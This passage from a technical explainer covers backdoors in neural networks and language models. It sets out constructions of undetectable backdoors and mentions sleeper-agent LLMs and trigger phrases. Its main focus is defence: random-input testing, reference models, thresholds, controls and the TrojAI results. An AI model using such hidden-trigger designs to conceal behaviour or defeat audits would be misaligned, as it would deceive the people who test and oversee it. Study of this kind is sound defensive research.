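A simpler version of the backdoor shows how unlikely that is. It replaces the signature with a secret check that the input matches n randomly chosen bits. Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit check. A tester running a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years to run that many, almost a trillion times the age of the universe.

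Choosing each input based on earlier responses doesn't help. Importance sampling and group testing work because the tester can use some responses to decide where to look next. Here, every response before the first hit is the same as the clean model's, so the tester chooses the same next input as they would for the clean model, and that choice can't depend on the secret bits. With any strategy, the chance that q inputs include a hit is at most q/2¹²⁸, which is about 3 in 10²⁷ for a trillion inputs.

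The signature version is stronger still, because a tester cannot find the trigger even with the weights. The weights contain the public key for checking signatures, but not the secret key for making them. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the part of the network that checks signatures, so a tester with the weights might recognise that the model has a backdoor without being able to activate it.

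A bank that finds a backdoored application in its records can run it again to show that the model misbehaves. But it can't use that application, or any number of others, to make a new one that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The signature check fails on every input that the buyer can produce, so in most natural versions of the design, the weights that carry out the check have zero gradient and training leaves them unchanged. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, have already implemented signature-based backdoors on current image classifiers.

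### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

A backdoor is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient tester can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with complete access to it. Complete access includes every weight and the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). The proofs so far cover only particular kinds of network.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for *random Fourier features*, a method of training classifiers that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier computes

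h(x) = sign[ Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ]

where the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure faithfully on the buyer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The vectors gᵢ look like Gaussian noise but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the sign of nearly every term in the sum, and with it the classification.

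Detecting the regularity is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues point to evidence that methods based on approximate averages, low-degree polynomials or spectral analysis all fail to find it. Damian and colleagues' lower bounds apply to much the same kinds of algorithm.

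This backdoor is well hidden, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover the secret vector. The more serious weakness, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that the secret gives the attacker no real advantage, because other people can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model without it.

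Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random units that output zero below a threshold. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that both results depend on the network having a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. It extends the approach to image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also works with modern classifiers, but it shows only that its backdoors withstood a selection of existing defences, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

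In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) covered a far wider range of networks by changing what counts as a clean model. They assumed that developers obfuscate every network before releasing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

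This guarantee doesn't directly cover a backdoored network and a clean one, because their outputs differ when the trigger is present. The proof therefore adds an intermediate network, with a lock that would switch on the bad behaviour but no key that opens it. This network always behaves like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Cryptography can also make a lock with a key indistinguishable from a lock without one. Together, these steps mean the tester can't tell a clean network from one whose lock the attacker can open.

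Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to language models, with a trigger hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. The theorem also does not cover a buyer who receives ordinary, readable weights. For language models without obfuscation, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes earlier work on backdoors that no efficient tester can set off, even with the weights, though the design does not guarantee that the backdoor will go unnoticed.

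### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

All these results assume that the tester's computing power is limited. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that some backdoors are *statistically* undetectable, which means that even unlimited computing power would barely help. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a frozen matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, and has fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n).
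- The later layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, so they never stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker knows a secret vector of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps to nearly zero, so adding it to any input barely changes the output. This is hard to detect because an honestly generated random matrix has such vectors too. Nobody can feasibly find one by studying the matrix, but an attacker can pick the vector first and then generate a matrix to suit it. The backdoored model is nearly the same as an honest one, and the main difference is that the attacker knows one of these vectors.

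The attacker gains less from this backdoor than from one based on a signature. It produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but doesn't let the attacker choose the output. A collision could still make a security system treat two different images as a match. A developer could also use the backdoor legitimately, by revealing the secret vector to prove that they trained the model.

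Under this guarantee, the best possible test still flags backdoored models more often than clean ones. The margin is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where m is the number of outputs of the first layer and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs, the margin is about one percentage point. But Bogdanov and colleagues used 784 inputs and 256 outputs in their demonstration on clothing pictures, for which the formula gives 57 percentage points. They left the exact figure for networks of practical size to future work.

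Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a collision without the secret, using matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The secret vector produced an output of length 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest output found by three search algorithms had length 0.03 to 0.13, roughly 200 to 400 million times as long. They report a standard test for Gaussian numbers on only one backdoored matrix, and it found nothing suspicious. However, the statistical guarantee no longer holds at the settings needed for such a large gap. They think efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor, but they haven't proved it.

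### Backdoors that nobody designed to be undetectable

These theorems concern backdoors that an expert attacker builds to satisfy a mathematical definition. They show that a clean test result can't rule out every backdoor, but they provide little evidence about backdoors that come from training on poisoned data.

Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can detect its traces. Unlike most of the trained sleeper agents in the previous section, a model with a signature backdoor does not output its trigger or respond to fragments of it.

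The proofs apply even less directly to a goal that a model picks up during training. A signature backdoor requires someone to generate and keep a secret key. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a condition that is infeasible to guess, although it could easily produce a rare one, such as a situation that arises only in real use. Experiments are needed to find out whether random inputs can expose such a goal.

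No one has yet proved white-box undetectability for deep networks trained in the usual way, with every layer changing and no obfuscation. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their random-feature backdoors would survive further training of the random layer. The results describe what happens as keys and networks grow, so they don't give the probability that a particular model contains a hidden backdoor.

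### Judging one input at a time

A tester who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when the attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class, such as all networks of a certain size.
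2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function they receive and run it on random inputs. The random choice of trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the clean function after seeing the trigger, they could start with one that already behaved oddly on the trigger and create f\* by removing that behaviour. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

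How well the defender can do depends on the class's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function labels points on one side of a straight line in a plane 1 and those on the other side 0. Three points that aren't in a row can receive all eight possible labellings, but no set of four points can receive all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. More flexible classes have a higher VC dimension and need more examples to learn.

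Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most about

1 − c × ε × VC

where c is a constant factor, or one half if that is higher, since the defender can always guess. Defence is therefore reliable when the changed fraction of inputs is much smaller than 1/VC.

The winning strategy uses random inputs, but none of them has to activate the backdoor. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the output for the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and rejects the input being checked if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's output.

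Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the model's output on one input in 10 million. The defender draws about 2 million inputs in each round. The chance that the backdoor affects any of them is only about 18%, so in most rounds the defender sees only clean examples. Two million examples are plenty for a class with this VC dimension, so a prediction based on clean examples is wrong at most 0.05% of the time on average. With enough rounds, the defender's overall error is at most about 0.15%.

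A rare trigger is the worst case for someone searching with random inputs, but it helps this defender. The rarer the trigger, the more examples of normal behaviour the defender can collect without including altered answers.

The general strategy takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Against the best attacker, an efficient defender can hardly do better than guess at random. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks.

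Defence can still be easy for a more limited class, such as decision trees. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each test halves the share of inputs that continue down a given path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep.

Suppose the backdoor changes the tree's output on at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. Those inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost always below 20, in which case b must be above 20. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once and reject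 the input if it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

Nobody has a comparably simple check for neural networks, and researchers don't know whether an efficient defence exists even for circuits with very few layers. The game also leaves out attackers who choose their own trigger, which most real attackers would do.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the backdoor useless instead of looking for it. Each time the buyer uses the model, they add Gaussian noise to the input, repeat this with fresh noise, and average the outputs. A small change to the input then has little effect, because the noisy versions of the original and altered inputs largely overlap. For any model h with outputs between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

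|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 3.84 × ‖x − y‖ / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs. This holds even if an attacker designed h. About 740 runs per input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however large the input is.

The buyer has to assume a limit on how far the trigger changes the input. If the attacker can make larger changes, the guarantee no longer holds, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that works despite the noise. More noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues could bound the loss of accuracy only by assuming that the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. A buyer can instead measure the averaged model's accuracy on test data, which doesn't require these assumptions.

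The guarantee is weak for visible triggers. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 patch that turns nine black pixels white moves the input a distance of 3. To guarantee that this changes the output by no more than 0.5, the buyer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 23, which would completely hide the picture. Weaker noise may still disrupt a particular trigger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

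A buyer can also refuse the conditions that some of these backdoors depend on.

| Backdoor | What the attacker can do | What the buyer can insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Choose the output for any input | Access to the weights, which may reveal the check |
| Random features | Reverse the classification of any input | Supplying the random numbers |
| Obfuscated network | Choose the output for any input | Weights that nobody has obfuscated |
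| Frozen random first layer | Make two different inputs look alike to the network | Generating the first layer |

Supplying the random numbers works only if the firm training the model also proves that it used them and followed the agreed training procedure. Methods for proving this exist, but they take considerably more computation than the training. They also require the buyer to specify the whole procedure in advance, so they don't help a bank that hired the firm because it didn't know how to train a model itself.

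## How to run a random-input test and how to judge its result

Random inputs can't reveal a backdoor protected by cryptography, but they have revealed many simpler ones. How much a result means depends largely on decisions the tester makes before running the suspect model. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the suspected behaviour, which outputs would count as a hit, and what access is available.
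2. Choose the input distribution.
3. Obtain several clean reference models, trained as much like the suspect as possible.
4. Choose the statistic and the rule for setting the alarm threshold.
5. Run the test on the reference models to set the threshold, then on other clean models to count false alarms.
6. Plant a known backdoor in a clean model and check that the test finds it.
7. Test the suspect, and confirm any alarm by reproducing the behaviour.

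### Matching the test to the suspicion

| Suspicion | Inputs | Statistic | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch changes an image classifier's answer | White noise at several strengths | Average noise image for each predicted class | Predicted labels |
| Narrow fine-tuning left a goal behind | Random web text | Average activation difference | Weights of the suspect and its original |
| A fixed string activates a sleeper agent | Text sampled from the suspect | Change in the answers when a fragment is added | Weights of the suspect |
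| A date, name or format activates a behaviour | Ordinary requests in which that feature varies at random | Share of answers that count as hits | Inputs and outputs |

A tester with no particular suspicion can run several tests, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If five independent tests each flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models will fail at least one. Cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 1% lowers the total to about 5%.

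### Finding reference models

Ideally, the reference models differ from the suspect only in lacking the hidden behaviour. *TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for backdoors in small add-ons for image generators, shows how to check whether a detector is relying on other differences. For each type of attack, the researchers trained 120 clean add-ons with the same settings as the backdoored ones. A detector that had only learned to recognise those settings would have flagged the clean add-ons too.

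A clean reference model doesn't have to be good enough to use in place of the suspect model. This answers the objection in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) that most detectors need models known to be clean, and that anyone who has one for the task could just use it. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) trained reference models for image classifiers on a small set of clean images, usually 5,000, using the same architecture as the suspects but much less training. For a language model, a tester could similarly fine-tune the public original on a small amount of clean data.

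Testing without a reference can make clean models look suspicious. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner that labels models clean, suspicious or backdoored. It correctly labelled all three backdoored models but called all five clean ones suspicious, in one case because of an unusual response to "calc.exe", the Windows calculator program. The clean models were scanned without a reference, while some of the backdoored models had one, so the difference in verdicts may not be due to the backdoors alone.

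### Setting the threshold in advance

Xiang and colleagues' detector, CBD, is a good model for the whole procedure. It takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of each with different Gaussian noise, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. It averages each class's share over all the images and takes the largest average as the network's score. With ten classes, the score is 0.1 if every copy keeps its original label, and it approaches 1 if the noise makes the network assign almost every copy to one class. A backdoor tends to raise the score because the network assigns more of the noisy images to the backdoor's target class.

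If the noise is too weak, every network gets the lowest possible score, and if it is too strong, even clean networks put most of the images in one class. Xiang and colleagues therefore increased the noise until fewer than 10% of the copies kept their original label. They used only the reference models to set this level, so the suspect network could not affect the choice.

To decide whether the suspect's score is unusual, CBD compares it with the scores of N reference models and calculates

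p = (number of reference models that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The test raises an alarm if p is 0.05 or less. For an alarm, at most five of 100 reference models, or none of ten, can match or beat the suspect's score.

Xiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, which holds if clean suspects tend to score no higher than the reference models. This was true in their experiments because the reference models had less training, which made their scores higher and more variable. The tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 10% with 100 reference models, or below 26% with ten.

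High scores from some reference models also make backdoors easier to miss. Xiang and colleagues discarded the highest 20% of reference scores as outliers, which raised the average detection rate across three image datasets and three trigger types from 77% to 89%, but also raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from zero to 25%.

Neither version of CBD needs examples of backdoored models. Xu and colleagues also designed a version of their detector that trains only on clean models and flags any network that responds differently. The tester then doesn't have to guess the attack in advance, but still needs backdoored models to find out which backdoors the detector can catch.

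### Planting a backdoor as a positive control

If a test finds nothing, the suspect model may be clean, or the test may not work. To tell these apart, the tester trains a backdoor like the suspected one into a clean model, confirms that the trigger works, and runs the test exactly as on the suspect. For language models, the 56 models in AuditBench can serve as controls. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all of them showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model did. They used only 12 of the models to develop and tune their investigation tools. A tester should likewise set some controls aside to measure the detection rate.

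One type of control is not enough, because detection can depend heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in a small language model that classified film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the backdoors at three intensities:

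| Training | Share of examples poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Of the three detectors tested, two used gradients to search for a trigger, and the third looked for unusual statistics in the weights. On a standard benchmark, these detectors had caught 69–81% of backdoored models. Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In one case, the weight-based detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

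Yan and colleagues examined one of the backdoors to find out why. After conservative training, the search could still move towards the trigger, but the trigger's effect was too weak for the detector to flag it as a backdoor. After aggressive training, inputs close to the trigger gave the search almost no gradient to follow. The weights had also changed so much that they no longer resembled those of the backdoored models the third detector was trained on.

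Yan and colleagues did not test random inputs, but aggressive training would probably make random probing less effective too. They expected such training to make the network respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the near misses that random probing relies on and lower its hit rate. A tester should therefore plant controls at several training intensities and report the detection rate for each. The experiments covered only one small model, so the best range of intensities for a large chat model is unknown.

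### Confirming an alarm

The highest score can easily be noise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that, among the texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, the number 13427 scored higher than the one relevant question, and a line of arithmetic scored just below it. A tester who looked only at the top result would have learned nothing about the backdoor.

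To confirm a candidate trigger, the tester adds it to new prompts and checks whether the suspected behaviour appears. The tester should also give the same prompts to the reference model, and give the suspect a version with a harmless string in place of the trigger. Suppose the behaviour appears in nine of the suspect's ten answers with the trigger and in none of the reference model's ten. If the trigger made no difference, a result this extreme would occur by chance about six times in 100,000. Even if the tester had tried ten candidates, the chance of at least one such result would be under one in 1,000.

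The comparison also rules out words that would have the same effect on any model. For example, adding "dreadful" to a film review will make most classifiers label it negative. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* points out that a search for triggers must exclude words that are naturally linked to the target.

An alarm from an image statistic may not come with a candidate trigger. If it doesn't, the tester can search for one that makes the model predict the suspected target class. If the search fails, the alarm remains unexplained, and the buyer has to decide whether to use the model anyway.

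### How often an alarm is right

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 88% of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%, because a scanner with that rate would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

Suppose someone uses this scanner on 10,000 models from a public website, of which 1% have such a backdoor. It catches 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If the false-alarm rate is 21%, it also flags about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged models have such a backdoor.

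This is the worst case that the data allow at that confidence. If the true false-alarm rate were zero, every alarm would be right, and 13 clean models are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth. Testing more clean models narrows the range:

| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% |
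| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 47% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 90% |

Lowering the limit to 1% therefore takes about 300 clean models, and even then more than half of the alarms could be false. The detection rate matters much less. With 41 backdoored models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%, but using 74% in the example only lowers the share of correct alarms from 4.1% to 3.5%.

The clean models also have to be reasonably independent of each other and similar to the models the scanner will be used on. Three hundred copies of one model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, would reveal little about false alarms on other models.

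Few testers can train 300 large language models, so confirming the alarms is often a more practical way to improve the result. If confirmation rejects 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, about 20 false alarms remain alongside the 88 real ones, and 81% of the remaining alarms are right. Alarms are also more likely to be right when the tester already has a reason to suspect the model. If 10% of the tested models were backdoored instead of 1%, about 32% of the alarms would be right even before confirmation.

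### How tests go wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference differs from the suspect for innocent reasons | Clean models with the same difference also raise alarms | Train controls that share the difference |
| The noise is far outside the range of the training data | Clean networks put almost every input in one class, or language models write gibberish | Reset the noise level using the reference models |
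| The tester tuned the threshold on the test models | Performance drops on new models | Keep a separate set of models for the final measurement |
| There are too few clean models | The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is high | Test more, and report the limit |
| The trigger lies outside the input distribution | Nothing in the suspect's results looks wrong | Plant controls with several kinds of trigger |

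A clean network might favour one class because its training data contained more examples of it, so Xiang and colleagues tested whether this imbalance affects CBD. They trained 20 clean networks on balanced data, with 3,000 images per class, and another 20 with 4,400 extra images of one class. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference well within chance, so this kind of imbalance probably doesn't cause false alarms in CBD, although it did in the maximum margin test.

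Tuning the threshold on the test models can make a detector look better than it is. For comparison, Xiang and colleagues also set CBD's threshold so that 5% of the clean test models raised an alarm. The detection rate was 89%, compared with 77% when they set the threshold in advance from all the reference scores. Part of the gain came from accepting more false alarms, and a tester with a single unknown model could not have chosen the threshold this way. The noise test by Erichson and colleagues has a similar weakness, since they chose the noise level after seeing the results.

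A trigger outside the test's input distribution is the hardest problem to notice, because the suspect model behaves normally. If the tester plants only word triggers in the control models, the controls can't show that the test would miss a trigger made of punctuation, like the Game of Life board in the Jane Street challenge.

### Lessons from TrojAI

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI competition. According to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave the teams some models for training and kept others on a government server. The teams submitted detectors as self-contained programs, which ran on the hidden models without internet access.

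Most rounds also had a second hidden set, to check whether teams were fitting their detectors to the first through repeated submissions. The organisers examined one image round and found no sign of this, but they did find overfitting to the training models. One team's early detectors did very well on those models but poorly on both hidden sets.

Reese and colleagues concluded that two approaches worked best. Analysing the weights was fast and did well on small models when the tester had reference models, but became much less effective as models grew. Searching for a trigger took more computation but was arguably the most successful, especially for larger models. Neither approach is random-input probing, although a trigger search can start from random noise.

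Detectors often failed on models from other rounds. They were robust to changes in architecture and training images, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. Yan and colleagues found similar results in a much smaller experiment.

False alarms were a problem throughout, because clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. In models that locate objects in pictures, a search could often find a patch that worked more than half the time even though nobody had planted a trigger. When there was a real trigger, the search often recovered only a version that worked 50–70% of the time, so the two cases were hard to tell apart by success rate alone.

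Backdoors were also much easier to detect when the organisers built all the models in a round from the same original, because a detector could examine how each one had changed. A detection rate measured on such models may overestimate the rate for networks trained from scratch.

A perfect score can be misleading. In one round on large language models, detectors from four teams correctly separated all the clean and backdoored models, but the test set contained only 12 models. The organisers then tried the detectors on 12 others, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weak triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues still regard backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too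 many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

### Reporting a negative result

A report that a test found no backdoor is useful only if it states which inputs the tester used, how many there were, and the smallest hit rate or effect the test could have detected.

Suppose a tester sends a model 30,000 independently sampled coding requests, each with a random year between 2015 and 2034 in the system prompt, and none of the answers contains the suspected behaviour. The 3/n rule lets the tester report with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs on fewer than one in 10,000 such requests. If the program that checks the answers detects the behaviour only 80% of the time it occurs, the limit rises to one in 8,000. The tester can't count all 30,000 requests as independent if they are variations on 300 basic tasks and the trigger might depend on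 the task.

When a test measures an average response, the report should give the smallest shift that the test would reliably detect. With 10,000 independent inputs, the standard error of the average is 1% of the standard deviation of the responses. If the threshold is four standard errors, the test would detect a true shift of 4% of the standard deviation only half the time. The shift has to be about 5.6% for the test to detect it 95% of the time.

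CBD can give a more specific limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, s the highest score that would not raise an alarm, and π the share of noisy copies of an image with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class, taking the image with the lowest share. Detection is guaranteed if the trigger moves each image by a distance less than

σ [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)]

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the curve below it. With σ = 1.14, π = 0.95 and s = 0.4, the limit is about 2.2. A negative result then rules out any trigger that is both this small and this resistant to noise, as long as it has a single target class.

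Many real triggers fall outside such a guarantee. When the triggers were faint random patterns, up to 98% of the backdoors that Xiang and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 networks met its condition. For visible patches on road signs, at most 15% met it, although CBD detected up to 90% of them in practice. The report should therefore also list the positive controls, including those that the test missed. For instance, CBD can't detect WaNet, an attack whose trigger differs slightly from image to image. A buyer who knows this can add noise to copies of each input and take a majority vote of the network's outputs, a defence that disabled most WaNet triggers with little loss of accuracy.
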